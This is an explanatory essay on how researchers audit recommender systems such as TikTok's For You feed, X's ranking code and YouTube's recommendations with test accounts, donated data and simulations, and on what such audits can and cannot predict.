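# Black-box audits of recommender systems: what test accounts and simulated environments reveal about future behaviour

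## What black-box access to a recommender system lets an auditor see

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as the videos in TikTok's For You feed, the next clip on YouTube, or the posts on X or Facebook. The companies that own these systems rarely let outsiders inspect them, so researchers, journalists and regulators study them through audits. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) uses Metaxa and colleagues' definition of an algorithm audit, in which the auditor repeatedly and systematically feeds an algorithm inputs and infers from the outputs how it works. An auditor who can only supply inputs and observe outputs has black-box access.

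*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began testing for racial discrimination in housing. A typical later study sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one from an "Emily" and one from a "Lakisha", and counted the replies. Online audits similarly compare the feeds of two accounts that differ in one respect. But a feed is more complicated than an employer's response to a résumé, because it depends on many things the auditor doesn't control or observe.

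### How a feed comes together

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) uses the code that X published in 2025 to trace what happens after a user opens the For You feed.

The software begins by gathering candidates. From everything on the service it pulls about 1,700 posts, some by accounts Marta follows and some by strangers, which it finds with models of users' interests and interactions. Then comes ranking. A machine-learning model estimates how likely Marta is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on, fifteen probabilities in all. The software multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

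score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*p*₁₅

Further multipliers adjust the score. With the default values in the code, a reply by someone Marta does not follow keeps about 56% of its score (0.75 × 0.75).

X filters posts before and after ranking. It removes duplicates, posts Marta has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. If X has switched on the relevant filters, it also removes posts that its language model, Grok, has labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence. Finally, X mixes the remaining posts with advertisements, suggested accounts and other modules.

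X has since published newer code, and other services arrange the steps differently. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) quotes YouTube engineers who describe retrieving a few hundred candidate videos and then scoring them. It also notes that YouTube runs separate recommenders for its home page, search results, autoplay and short videos, each with its own team and objectives, so a finding about one may not hold for another.

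A black-box auditor, like a user, sees only the recommender system's final output. If a post about a bus strike in Leeds never reaches a user, the system may have failed to retrieve it, given it a low score, filtered it out, or run out of room for it. These possibilities look identical from outside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that such access prevents an auditor from studying a system's components separately.

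### Six things a recommendation depends on

Marta's feed at a given moment depends on six factors. Labelling each with a letter will make it easier to specify which ones a test holds constant.

- ***M*, the trained model.** This is the part that turns information about Marta and a post into probabilities. Its behaviour comes from past data, and it changes whenever the company retrains or replaces it.
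- ***A*, the account's visible attributes.** Age, gender, location, language and type of phone belong here. On X so does a paid subscription, which the code passes to the system that sets the ranking parameters.
- ***H*, the interaction history.** This is the record of what the account has seen and how it responded, down to how long Marta lingered on a video before swiping.
- ***I*, the items available.** No system can recommend a video that nobody has uploaded. On X the 48-hour rule means that the main ranking pipeline replaces its whole stock of posts every two days.
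- ***U*, other users' data.** TikTok, as Meßmer and Degeling describe it, first shows a new video to a small number of people and uses their reactions to decide who else should get it.
- ***S*, the company's settings.** These are the weights, thresholds, on-off switches and hand-written rules around the model.

With *t* for the time, and *F* for the feed:

*F*ₜ = *f*(*M*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *I*ₜ, *U*ₜ, *S*ₜ) + chance

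The last term is there because two identical accounts can receive different feeds. X's code, for example, has an option to add random noise to the ranking. Auditors therefore need to measure how much the feeds of identical accounts differ (the noise baseline) before they call any difference an effect.

The six also affect each other. What Marta does at breakfast is part of *H* by lunchtime. It is also part of *U* for everyone else, and it may be used to train the next *M*. In this feedback loop, recommendations change behaviour, and that behaviour becomes data for later recommendations.

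*S* is easy to underrate, but changing it alone can reverse the order of two posts. Under weights that X disclosed in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like (13.5 against 0.5). Suppose only likes and replies count, and Marta has two candidate posts. She has a 40% chance of liking a repair video and a 1% chance of replying to it. The other post is a quarrel about cycle lanes, which she has a 5% chance of liking and a 4% chance of replying to. The video scores 0.20 + 0.135 = 0.335 and the quarrel scores 0.025 + 0.54 = 0.565, so the quarrel ranks first. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), X published weights in August 2026 that cut the figure for a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. With only that number changed, the video scores 0.25 and the quarrel 0.225, so the video ranks first, even though Marta, the posts and the model's estimates have not changed.

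Sandvig and colleagues recognized early on that a program and its data have to be studied together. Part of Reddit's ranking code was already public in 2014, but expert programmers still disagreed openly about what it did. Some of them tried to settle the disagreement by running the code on data and looking at the result.

### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

For AI systems in general, Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access opens up the system itself, including the trained weights and the calculations made with them. Grey-box access covers the levels in between. They use "outside-the-box" access to mean information about how a company built and deployed a system, such as documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. They put source code in this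 last group, while Cen and Alur (2024) count it as white-box in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Cen and Alur's usage fits recommender systems better, because the code that filters and mixes items is part of the system.

Cen and Alur compare a black-box audit to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to both crash-testing it and taking it apart. They argue for testing the finished model because the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor who has read everything about how a company made a model may still not know what it does. Querying the model gives evidence about how that particular model behaves.

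A crash-tester picks the wall and the speed, but an outside auditor with black-box access to a live recommender controls only two of the six inputs, and one of those only in part. The auditor picks *H*, by making an account watch and like things, and some of *A*. The company and the public supply *M*, *I*, *U* and *S*.

The information that black-box access leaves out can matter a great deal. Around 2017, Facebook began to count an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a like. Its own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider with test accounts might have noticed angrier feeds but could not have seen the weight of five, which was in *S*. Whether auditors can do without such information is disputed. X is the best case for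 examining that dispute because researchers have both tested its system from outside and read it from inside.

### Three settings for a test

Most published audits of feeds use the live service, with current content and continuing updates. Researchers open accounts and control what those accounts do. Only this setting has the real *M*, *I*, *U* and *S*, and all four can change during the test. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) concludes that nobody can run exactly the same experiment twice, even to compare a test with a control, because past actions affect every result. This is right about repeating a test later but slightly too pessimistic about controls. Two new accounts run side by side on the same afternoon face nearly the same items and users and, usually, the same model, so a difference between them larger than the noise baseline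 points to whatever the auditor varied. However, production settings on X can differ between experiment groups, and an auditor cannot tell whether the company has put two accounts in different groups.

A company can also set up a test environment, which runs a copy of its software on separate servers, away from real users. If the company fixes the model and the data at one date, the copy is frozen. British and European regulators have legal powers to demand tests of this general kind. An auditor can run the same input on a frozen copy a hundred times, then change one setting and run it again, which the live service does not allow. However, the items and the crowd in the copy start to go out of date the day it is made. The auditor also has to trust that the copy is faithful. Bekavac and Mayer describe a similar problem with published code, which readers cannot confirm is the code that runs.

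In a simulation, artificial users, artificial content or both stand in for real ones. Without a company's help, researchers have to build the recommender too. Möller and colleagues did this to look for echo chambers. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 algorithm audits, excluded their study because it tested hypothetical algorithms instead of a real one. Published code can bring a simulation somewhat closer to the real system. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* reconstructs X's 2023 architecture and then tries the 2026 weights in it. No outsider could make that change to *S* on X itself.

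| | Researchers' accounts on the live service | Frozen copy in a company's test environment | Simulation built by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M*, trained model | Reproduces it; updates continue | Fixes it at the copy's date | Leaves it out; uses a substitute |
| *A*, attributes | Reproduces those the auditor can set | Reproduces those the company allows | Fixes a few invented ones |
| *H*, interaction history | Reproduces it thinly, by script | Fixes stored histories, or uses scripted ones | Leaves out real ones, unless researchers have a data set |
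| *I*, items available | Reproduces them; they keep changing | Fixes them at the copy's date | Fixes a sample, or invents them |
| *U*, other users' data | Reproduces it; it keeps changing | Fixes it at the copy's date | Leaves it out, or invents it |
| *S*, company's settings | Reproduces them, unseen | Fixes them; the company can vary them | Fixes published or guessed values |

The table describes typical cases. If a company kept feeding new content into its test environment, for instance, the middle column would look more like the column to its left.

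### The main audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues listed five audit designs: reading the code, surveying users or collecting their data, scraping, using sock puppets, and hiring people to act as testers. Bandy's list drops the user survey and adds the "carrier puppet", a fake account whose actions affect real users. Meßmer and Degeling, writing for auditors under the European Union's Digital Services Act, list eight types, including studies of company documents and of how a platform's systems fit together. The discussion below relies mostly on four designs.

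A sock-puppet audit uses accounts that researchers control and that pose as ordinary users. Its strength is that the auditor decides what each account watches and can change one thing at a time. But the auditor also has to guess how people behave, and a poor guess produces a feed that no real person would get. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has a language model operate the accounts, with personas drawn from survey data. To address concerns about realism, the paper compares each persona only with itself under different conditions, so that the model's habits cancel out. This makes the comparison between conditions more reliable, but it gives less support to claims about how much of a given kind of content real people see.

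Data donated by users solves the problem of realism because it reflects their real histories. In the DataSkop project, volunteers donated their YouTube recommendations during the 2021 German federal election campaign. The weakness of this method is that volunteers may not represent all users. DataSkop recruited through public channels, which reached some kinds of user far more easily than others.

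Scraping, the automatic collection of pages or search results, can cover a great deal of content over long periods without the company's cooperation. It usually misses personalisation (*A* and *H* are blank in the notation above), which is a serious limitation when auditing a recommender system.

Code review can show that a mechanism exists, whereas the other three designs only let an auditor infer it. But the values that matter are often stored outside the code. In the code Bekavac and Mayer read, all 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero, and X sets the real ones at runtime. Code review is also very rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 audit studies, only one of which had inspected source code, and that study did not concern a recommender system.

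Sometimes one study design supplies evidence that another lacks. In an experiment on several million people, Twitter (now X) compared users who had its personalised timeline with a control group who did not. The personalised timeline amplified right-wing parties more than left-wing parties in six of the seven countries studied, all except Germany. The experiment was very strong evidence of an effect but did not explain it. Brown and colleagues then scraped Twitter and found that more people interacted with right-wing posts, some of them apparently to mock.

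### Observation, conditional prediction and forecast

An audit of any design can produce three kinds of claim. An observation describes what the system did, for example, that an account received these forty videos on a certain day. A conditional prediction describes what the system would do under stated inputs, for example, that with a given model, set of items and settings, an account that watches cycling videos to the end would get more of them than an account that skips them. A forecast describes what the system will do to real people at some later date.

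Cen and Alur draw a related line between retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour, and prospective ones, which test a system before release or on situations that have not yet arisen. Prospective audits in their sense yield conditional predictions. Getting from there to a forecast takes one more ingredient. Write *z* for one complete combination of the six dependencies. Then

P(later feed) = Σ P(feed | *z*) × P(*z* at the later date)

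where the sum runs over every combination that might occur. A good audit estimates the first factor, for the few values of *z* it tried. The second is the chance that the company retrains the model, that a war or an election changes what people post, that somebody edits a weight. No quantity of test accounts will supply it.

Cen and Alur also write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how an AI system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for the fixed function in their mathematics, which maps an input to an output, but in a recommender system the function and most of its inputs keep changing.

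A case from 2021 shows how easily the three claims can be confused. In July, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on hundreds of automated accounts that it had set to watch TikTok. One, programmed to linger on videos about sadness and depression, was getting a stream of depressing videos in under half an hour. According to AlgorithmWatch, Finnish researchers repeated the experiment in December and found no such "rabbit hole". The two results conflict only if the *Journal*'s finding was also a claim about how TikTok would go on treating accounts like these. By December, TikTok might have changed the model or a setting, or the supply of sad videos and the people watching them might have changed. The Finnish accounts may also have behaved a little differently from the *Journal*'s. An auditor could not tell from the feeds alone which of these explained the difference.

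## A TikTok audit repeated three and a half years later

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) reran earlier audits of the For You feed in January and February 2025, about three and a half years after the first of them. Following creators had changed the feed more than any other user action in the earlier audits, but in the repeat, watching videos for longer had the largest effect.

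TikTok may well have changed its recommender between the two audits, but other factors could also explain the different results. The teams measured feeds differently, and many of the likes and follows in the repeat audit may never have reached the recommender.

### The earlier audits

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran pairs of sock-puppet accounts on TikTok's website in the summer of 2021. Both accounts in a pair scrolled through the same number of posts in each of about 20 sessions, and one also performed an extra action, such as liking certain posts. If their feeds diverged faster than those of two idle accounts, Boeker and Urman attributed the difference to that action.

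The share of posts that differed between idle accounts grew by an average of 0.59% per session. It grew by 0.92% when one account liked posts, 0.98% when one watched some videos for longer, and 1.59% when one followed creators. Following clearly had the largest effect. Likes and watch time were so close that Boeker and Urman ranked likes second in their abstract and watch time second in their conclusion.

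Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, reached a similar ranking from real people's data. They collected TikTok histories from 347 volunteers, of which 220 were long enough to analyse. They labelled a video as personalised if, for instance, it shared a hashtag with a recent video that the user had liked or watched to the end. They compared the 40 users with the most personalised feeds and the 40 with the least. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and the second group 3%. Creators the users followed supplied 30% of the videos in the first group and 2% in the second. Watch time differed much less, averaging 93% of a video's length in the first group and 84% in the second.

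This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who like a lot of videos may differ from other people in many ways. The researchers also used likes and follows to decide which videos counted as personalised, so part of the link was built into the measure. The agreement between the two studies therefore adds less support than it seems to.

### How the repeat worked

Mosnar and colleagues also used the website and also ran accounts in pairs, with a control account and a "personalised" account going at the same time. Every account was new. In each session it scrolled through 250 videos and, by default, watched each one to the end or for two minutes, whichever came first. Each account had four sessions, about a day apart so that TikTok had time to react, which makes 1,000 videos in all. There were 17 scenarios:

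| What the scenario tested | Personalised account | Control account | Run twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Watched every video in full | Did the same | No |
| Location | Watched in full from Germany, France, Romania or Ukraine | Watched in full from the US | No |
| Watch time, random videos | Watched 25 videos per session for 50%, 75%, 100% or 200% of their length | Watched 25% of every video (100% in the last scenario) | No |
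| Watch time, by interest | Watched videos with chosen hashtags for 50%, 200% or 400% of their length | Watched 25% of every video (100% in the last two) | The 200% and 400% scenarios |
| Likes | Liked 10 random videos per session, videos with chosen hashtags, or videos by 30 top creators | Watched in full and liked nothing | The hashtag and creator scenarios |
| Follows | Followed 5 or 10 random creators per session | Watched in full and followed nobody | No |

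An exact repeat was impossible. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked a description of its database, which the new team had to reconstruct. The link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code did not lead to a working repository. The papers sometimes omitted details, such as how long an account should watch a video, and sometimes did not match their code. One of the 2021 accounts had an interest in "euro2020", a football tournament that few people were posting about by 2025, so the team drew up a new list of hashtags. The whole effort took about nine person-months.

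The team also corrected what it saw as mistakes. In some earlier scenarios, for example, accounts had watched a smaller percentage of each video's length when the video matched their supposed interests. Accounts also followed more creators in the repeat, with five or ten per session in 2025 compared with one every second session in 2021. Based on that increase alone, follows should have had a bigger effect in 2025.

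### Two noise baselines that don't compare

Both teams measured a noise baseline with identical accounts. Boeker and Urman reported an overlap of about 35%, and Mosnar and colleagues found a similarity of about 10%. The two percentages measure different things, but Mosnar and colleagues took the drop as a sign that TikTok's recommendations had become much more diverse.

The 35% is a share of posts: roughly a third of the posts that one account saw, its twin saw too. The 10% comes from hashtags. For any two videos *a* and *b*, the score is

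*J*(*a*, *b*) = hashtags on both videos ÷ hashtags on either video

so two videos that share 2 hashtags out of 10 score 20%. The team paired every video in one feed with every video in the other and took the average of all the scores.

Suppose two accounts receive the same 250 videos, and no two of those videos have a hashtag in common. The feeds overlap by 100% under the 2021 measure but by only 0.4% under the 2025 measure, because each video matches its own copy and none of the other 249, which gives an average of 1/250. Real videos share popular hashtags, which raises the score, but it stays far below 100%. The team got only about 20% when it compared the videos in a single account's feed with each other, so 10% for a pair of twin accounts is not especially low.

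The 2025 baseline is also uncertain, because Mosnar and colleagues give different figures for it. In their discussion of noise, control accounts with the same set-up are 11% similar on average, with a range from 2% to 28%. In their discussion of location, the control accounts, all in the US and all doing the same things, are 25% to 38% similar. To find out whether TikTok's feeds really became more varied, somebody would have to count the identical posts in the 2025 feeds, which should be possible because the team published its data.

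### What reversed, and by which measure

If an action personalises a feed, that feed should become less like the control's over time, so the team looked at the first 125 and the last 125 videos in a run to compare likes, follows and watch time. It used a looser test of similarity here, counting two videos as alike if they shared a hashtag or if a hashtag on one contained a hashtag on the other, as "cutecat" contains "cat".

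In the watch-time scenarios, similarity to the control fell by 2.06% when accounts watched random videos for longer and by 1.35% when they chose the videos by interest. It rose by 1.50% with follows and by 9.06% with random likes. Likes guided by hashtags made almost no difference. Mosnar and colleagues therefore ranked watch time first.

These shifts are small, and only two pairs of accounts tested follows. The team also compared the start and end of each personalised account's own feed. Similarity fell by 2.25% with follows, 1.58% with random watching and 0.28% with watching by interest. By this measure alone, follows would rank first, as in 2021. The team took the 2.25% drop as evidence that follows personalise the feed, but ranked them second.

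The team's third measure was the drop in average play count between the first and last 125 videos. As a feed becomes more personal, it should contain more niche videos with fewer plays.

| Scenarios | Change for control accounts | Change for personalised accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Random likes and follows | −18.30% | −67.15% |
| Likes by hashtag or creator | −66.15% | −63.80% |
| Longer watching of random videos | −37.60% | −2.11% |
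| Longer watching by interest | −64.35% | −69.73% |

Play counts were too noisy to rank anything with this few accounts, although they seem to show that random likes and follows have a very strong effect and that watching random videos for longer makes a feed less personal. The control accounts in the first two rows followed the same script, watching videos in full and doing nothing else, but their results differ by 48 points. That difference is about as large as the apparent effect of random likes and follows.

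Finally, the team counted how many recommended videos carried a hashtag matching an account's assigned interests. For accounts that watched such videos longer, the share rose steadily. For accounts that liked them, it fell until about the thousandth video, then rose above the share for watching. The team interprets this to mean that TikTok responds to likes by first trying other topics and only later recommending more of what users liked. If so, an audit's result depends on when it stops. However, four sessions of 250 videos make 1,000, so it is unclear how much data the team had after the turning point.

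Both hashtag measures showed an effect of location, but its size differed greatly between them. Under the strict score, feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the US. Under the looser test, the figures were around 65% for feeds from different countries and 80–90% for feeds within the US.

Mosnar and colleagues write that a different metric can lead to completely different findings, and they name their reliance on hashtags as the study's biggest limitation. They kept hashtags because the earlier studies had used them, which was reasonable for a repeat but makes "watch time now matters most" a fairly weak finding. The result for watch time itself is firmer. Watching videos four times brought clearly more videos with the chosen hashtags, while watching them twice had only a slightly larger effect than watching them once.

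### The likes and follows that went missing

Oddly, accounts that followed up to 40 creators ended up with feeds more like those of accounts that followed nobody. A later check by the team suggests a reason.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Mosnar and colleagues requested this data for their accounts and compared it with the accounts' actual activity. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for non-bot accounts that used only the website, so bot detection can't be the whole explanation. Likes and follows from the mobile app appeared as expected.

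The auditors may therefore have controlled only part of the interaction history (*H*). If the website did not send follows to the recommender, the recommender received the same information about both accounts in each follow scenario, and any difference between their feeds was noise.

TikTok could use a like and still leave it out of the export, so a gap in the file does not prove that the recommender never received the action. The late rise in the like scenario is weak evidence that some likes did reach it. Those accounts watched every video in full, as their controls did, so only the likes could have steered them towards the chosen hashtags, though the rise may have been chance.

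In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) checked how reliable TikTok's GDPR exports were between October and December 2024, just before the repeat began. Over nearly 30 sessions, their software controlled the mouse and keyboard of a desktop computer, found the like button by image recognition and liked some of the videos it watched. Every one of those likes was in TikTok's export, so web likes were not always lost. But they used only one sock-puppet account on TikTok and did not report on follows. TikTok may have changed its website around the new year, or it may have treated the two teams' accounts differently.

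### Banned accounts, adverts and changing buttons

TikTok banned five of the repeat audit's accounts towards the end and another 15 afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team dropped the country. Going by the table of scenarios, the study needed 42 accounts, so the bans may have hit nearly half of them, although some of the 20 banned accounts could have come from abandoned runs.

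Bans can distort results as well as interrupt them. TikTok flagged the German account as suspicious, so it did not complete its four sessions. Its feed was the only foreign one that resembled the American feeds, and the team thought the shorter run might be why. TikTok may also treat a suspicious account differently before banning it, and the auditor would then be studying how TikTok handles bots. Most of the 15 later bans occurred in scenarios without likes or follows, which include the watch-time scenarios behind the new headline result.

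The team suspected its proxy servers, which make an account appear to be in a chosen country. Some of these servers were not where the provider said they were. The same institute, the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava, had no accounts banned in a later audit. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts through TikTok's website in September 2025 and January 2026. By then the institute had written its own browser-control software, which avoids common signs of automation such as a missing audio service.

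The feed had also changed since 2021. About one video in four was now an advert and one in 20 was a livestream, both far more than in the earlier studies. An account that watches every video to the end therefore watches many more adverts than a similar account did in 2021.

TikTok changed the code of its web pages several times during the study, and the code differed between countries. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* gives the example of a bot that looks for a cookie button labelled "Allow All" and would get stuck if TikTok relabelled it "Accept". That failure is easy to notice, but it is much harder to spot that a bot's clicks on the like button have no lasting effect. The team discovered this problem only through the GDPR data.

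### Why the ranking might have changed

TikTok may have retrained its model or changed its settings (*M* or *S*) so that watch time counts for more. KInIT leans towards this explanation in its public summary, which describes an algorithm that now explores more before it personalises. The results are compatible with this explanation, but none of them rules out others.

The videos and the users (*I* and *U*) had changed too. Even between accounts run side by side, the size of a real difference can depend on what people are posting. For example, following a creator who posts three times a day could affect a feed more than following one who has stopped posting. The political results show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues gave four accounts an equal interest in both sides of US politics, and TikTok recommended more videos opposed to the right.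 Earlier audits had found a push towards right-leaning content. The researchers thought US events at the time might partly explain their result, but they could not tell how much.

The website is a third possible cause, and the study has direct evidence on it. Boeker and Urman also used the website, and follows had a large effect in 2021, so TikTok was presumably registering them then. If the site had stopped passing follows on to the recommender by 2025, they would have dropped down the ranking even if the recommender treated them as before.

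Auditors can rule this out by using the app. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran TikTok's Android app on simulated phones. They cloned accounts by replaying one account's viewing record to TikTok from new accounts, so that several accounts could start from the same history and then behave differently. Marking videos as "Not Interested" usually reduced a topic more than skipping them did, so at least one deliberate signal from the app reaches the recommender and can outweigh watch behaviour. However, the study examined how people get rid of content, so it does not show whether follows or watch time do more to bring it in. Kaplan and colleagues also note that nobody knows whether TikTok behaves the same way on the web and in the app.

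The remaining possible cause is the audit method, the only one the repeat can isolate. Different metrics produce different rankings from the same accounts, videos and weeks, so the choice of metric alone can reverse the finding. The script that accounts follow can matter just as much. In September 2025, Pecher and colleagues prepared one group of accounts with 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on a divisive topic, and another group with only the divisive videos. Both groups then watched and liked cooking videos whenever they came up. Among the accounts whose divisive topic was US politics, cooking came to dominate the feed in the first group, while politics stayed ahead for all 15 days in the second.

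The repeat can therefore show that the audit method affects the results and that the website may have lost part of the input, but it can't separate a change in the recommender from a change in the content. TikTok could separate them by running its 2021 model on 2025 videos in a test environment, if it still has the model.

### What the short repeats confirmed, and the case for more

Mosnar and colleagues ran four scenarios twice within their own study, with new accounts each time. In two scenarios, accounts watched videos that matched their interests two or four times over. In the other two, they liked videos by hashtag or by creator. The team found no significant differences between the first and second runs. This makes it less likely that quirks of particular accounts produced the results, and suggests that the findings held at least for the weeks of the study.

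The team did not repeat the follow scenarios or the pair of identical accounts that supplied the noise baseline. The claim that following an account no longer has the most influence on recommendations therefore rests on one run of each of two scenarios, and the website may not have recorded the follows.

Mosnar and colleagues argue from their experience that auditors should replace one-off audits with repeated ones, on several services at once and with more realistic simulated users. They point out that a regulator who tells a company to change its feed needs a test it can rerun to see whether the company did. A series of results would also make it easier to distinguish a change in the algorithm from a change in content. For example, if the same script gave a new result on TikTok but not on YouTube Shorts in the same week, a big news event would be a less likely explanation.

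Frequent measurement would also detect changes that a single study has to adjust for. Boeker and Urman noticed that the difference between identical accounts repeatedly dropped sharply around the end of the week. They suspected software updates and adjusted their figures to remove the drops. That made sense for comparing likes with follows, but anyone tracking how TikTok changes would want to keep them. Boeker and Urman also warned that their findings might be accurate only for "a small time window".

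Repeated audits need scripts that keep working when the website changes. KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes a system that separates the description of what an account should do from the code that does the clicking. When TikTok moves a button, engineers rewrite only the code. The system also takes a screenshot every second so researchers can see where a run went wrong. More accounts would help too. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 sock-puppet experiments for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), while the 2025 repeat used one or two pairs per scenario.

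Even a well-run series would need a long time to separate a long-term drift in political recommendations from the effect of current events. Pecher and colleagues estimated that this would take months, but their accounts were active for at most 16 days.

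## YouTube audits with scripted accounts and with real viewing histories

Sock puppet accounts are realistic only if their scripts resemble how people use a platform. Accounts in the repeated TikTok audit watched every video to the end or for two minutes by default, which few people do. Two large audits of YouTube, published ten weeks apart, handled this problem differently. In one, each account watched videos of a single political leaning and then followed YouTube's recommendations. In the other, accounts copied the viewing histories of real Americans.

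Scripted accounts with partisan viewing histories mostly got partisan recommendations. Accounts that copied the histories of real partisan users got recommendations more moderate than the videos those users went on to watch. Both results describe an older YouTube, since the journal received the scripted audit in August 2022 and the copying experiments ran in early 2023.

### 100,000 scripted partisans

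Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, began by scoring the politics of individual videos. They looked up who had shared a video on Twitter, and counted how many times those people followed well-known left-wing accounts (*L*) and right-wing accounts (*R*):

slant = (*R* − *L*) ÷ (*R* + *L*)

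If the people sharing a video followed such accounts 40 times in all, and 30 of those follows were of accounts on the right, the video scores +0.5. The researchers called videos scoring +0.6 or higher "very right" and those scoring below −0.6 "very left", with left, centre and right in between.

They then ran about 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos from one of the five categories, for 30 seconds per video. The puppets had no Google accounts, because phone verification is impractical at that scale, so YouTube could identify them only by their browser cookies. After this training, each puppet recorded its homepage, opened a randomly chosen training video and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

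Training had a large effect on the homepage. The first video was very right for 65.5% of very-right puppets and very left for 58.0% of very-left ones. Across the first eight videos, the shares were 48.0% and 33.6%. Puppets trained on centrist videos got a right or very-right video first 44% of the time and a centrist one 30% of the time. Haroon and colleagues read this as one sign of a right-wing bias in the algorithm, but a larger supply of popular right-wing videos could produce the same pattern (*I* instead of *M*, in the earlier notation).

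Less changed as the puppets followed the recommendations. The average slant of the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched moved from +0.77 to +0.79, and that of the very-left videos that very-left puppets watched moved from −0.75 to −0.79. Very-right puppets saw 37% more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at the start, but the increase was largest at the first step, at about 70%, so it does not look steady. Very-left puppets saw no lasting increase.

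The most worrying result was that 36% of puppets, and 40% of very-right puppets, were recommended at least one video from a list of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had put into categories such as "QAnon", "Conspiracy", "Alt-right" and "Socialist". None of these channels had been part of the training. They supplied a small share of recommendations, 1.2% at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth.

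Haroon and colleagues made clear that their puppets always took the next recommendation. The audit is therefore a conditional prediction of what would happen if users did the same.

### Bots that start as copies of a real person

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used real viewing histories. The research company Nielsen had recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. The team took runs of 120 consecutive videos from the histories of the heavier YouTube users. It picked 125 runs for its main experiment, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right channels. Such far-right runs made up only 1.12% of the total, so a random sample would have contained very few.

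For each run, the experiment worked like this:

1. Four bots, signed in to separate Google accounts, watch the person's first 60 videos in order. They watch each for half as long as the person did, up to ten minutes. YouTube now has the same interaction history for all four.
2. One bot, the control, carries on with the next 60 videos that the person actually watched.
3. The other three, the "counterfactual" bots, stop copying the person and follow a rule for 60 videos. One always takes the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picks at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
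4. The researchers score the partisanship of every video watched, using the political leaning of its channel, and subtract:

gap = partisanship of the control's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive gap means the person went on to watch more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have supplied. The team repeated most runs two or three times to allow for chance.

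The gap was positive under all three rules. It was small for centrist viewers and widened with the number of far-right videos in a person's history. Each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the gap for the bot that took the top sidebar recommendation. For somebody who had watched 40 of them, the increase comes to 0.12, or one and a half standard deviations on the team's partisanship scale. The gap did not grow or shrink as the bots took more steps, so this audit also showed no sign of a slide. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. Individual paths varied widely, though, and the viewing history and number of steps together explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap.

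Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap the user's "preference", which slightly overstates what it measures. The people in the Nielsen panel chose videos with YouTube's recommendations on the screen, so the control's path already contains some of the recommender's influence. The experiment compares a real mixture of choice and recommendation with recommendation alone, so it can't show what these people would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing.

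A second experiment measured how fast YouTube adapts when a user's viewing changes. A bot watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, its sidebar looked like any centrist's. The homepage also became roughly neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there 90 videos after the switch. When bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adapted just as fast, but the homepage took longer.

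These counts don't convert directly into days, because the bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days. The team could not rule out that slower viewing would have given different results.

In 2019, YouTube changed its recommender to reduce what it called borderline content, which might explain why earlier findings were more alarming than the team's. The team could not test this explanation because they would have had to run the bots on YouTube as it was before the change. The researchers considered that impossible, and it is impossible for anyone without a frozen copy of the system from that time.

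### How both results can be true

Two audits can reach different conclusions about the same recommender and both be right, because they compare its recommendations with different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of what a far-right viewer watches is far-right. A bot that copies this viewer and then follows recommendations gets 30% far-right videos, while a bot that copies a centrist gets 5%. Haroon and colleagues compared bots with different politics, as in 30% against 5%, and concluded that YouTube gives partisans partisan videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared bots with the viewers they copied, as in 30% against 50%, and concluded that YouTube's recommendations are more moderate than what those viewers watch.

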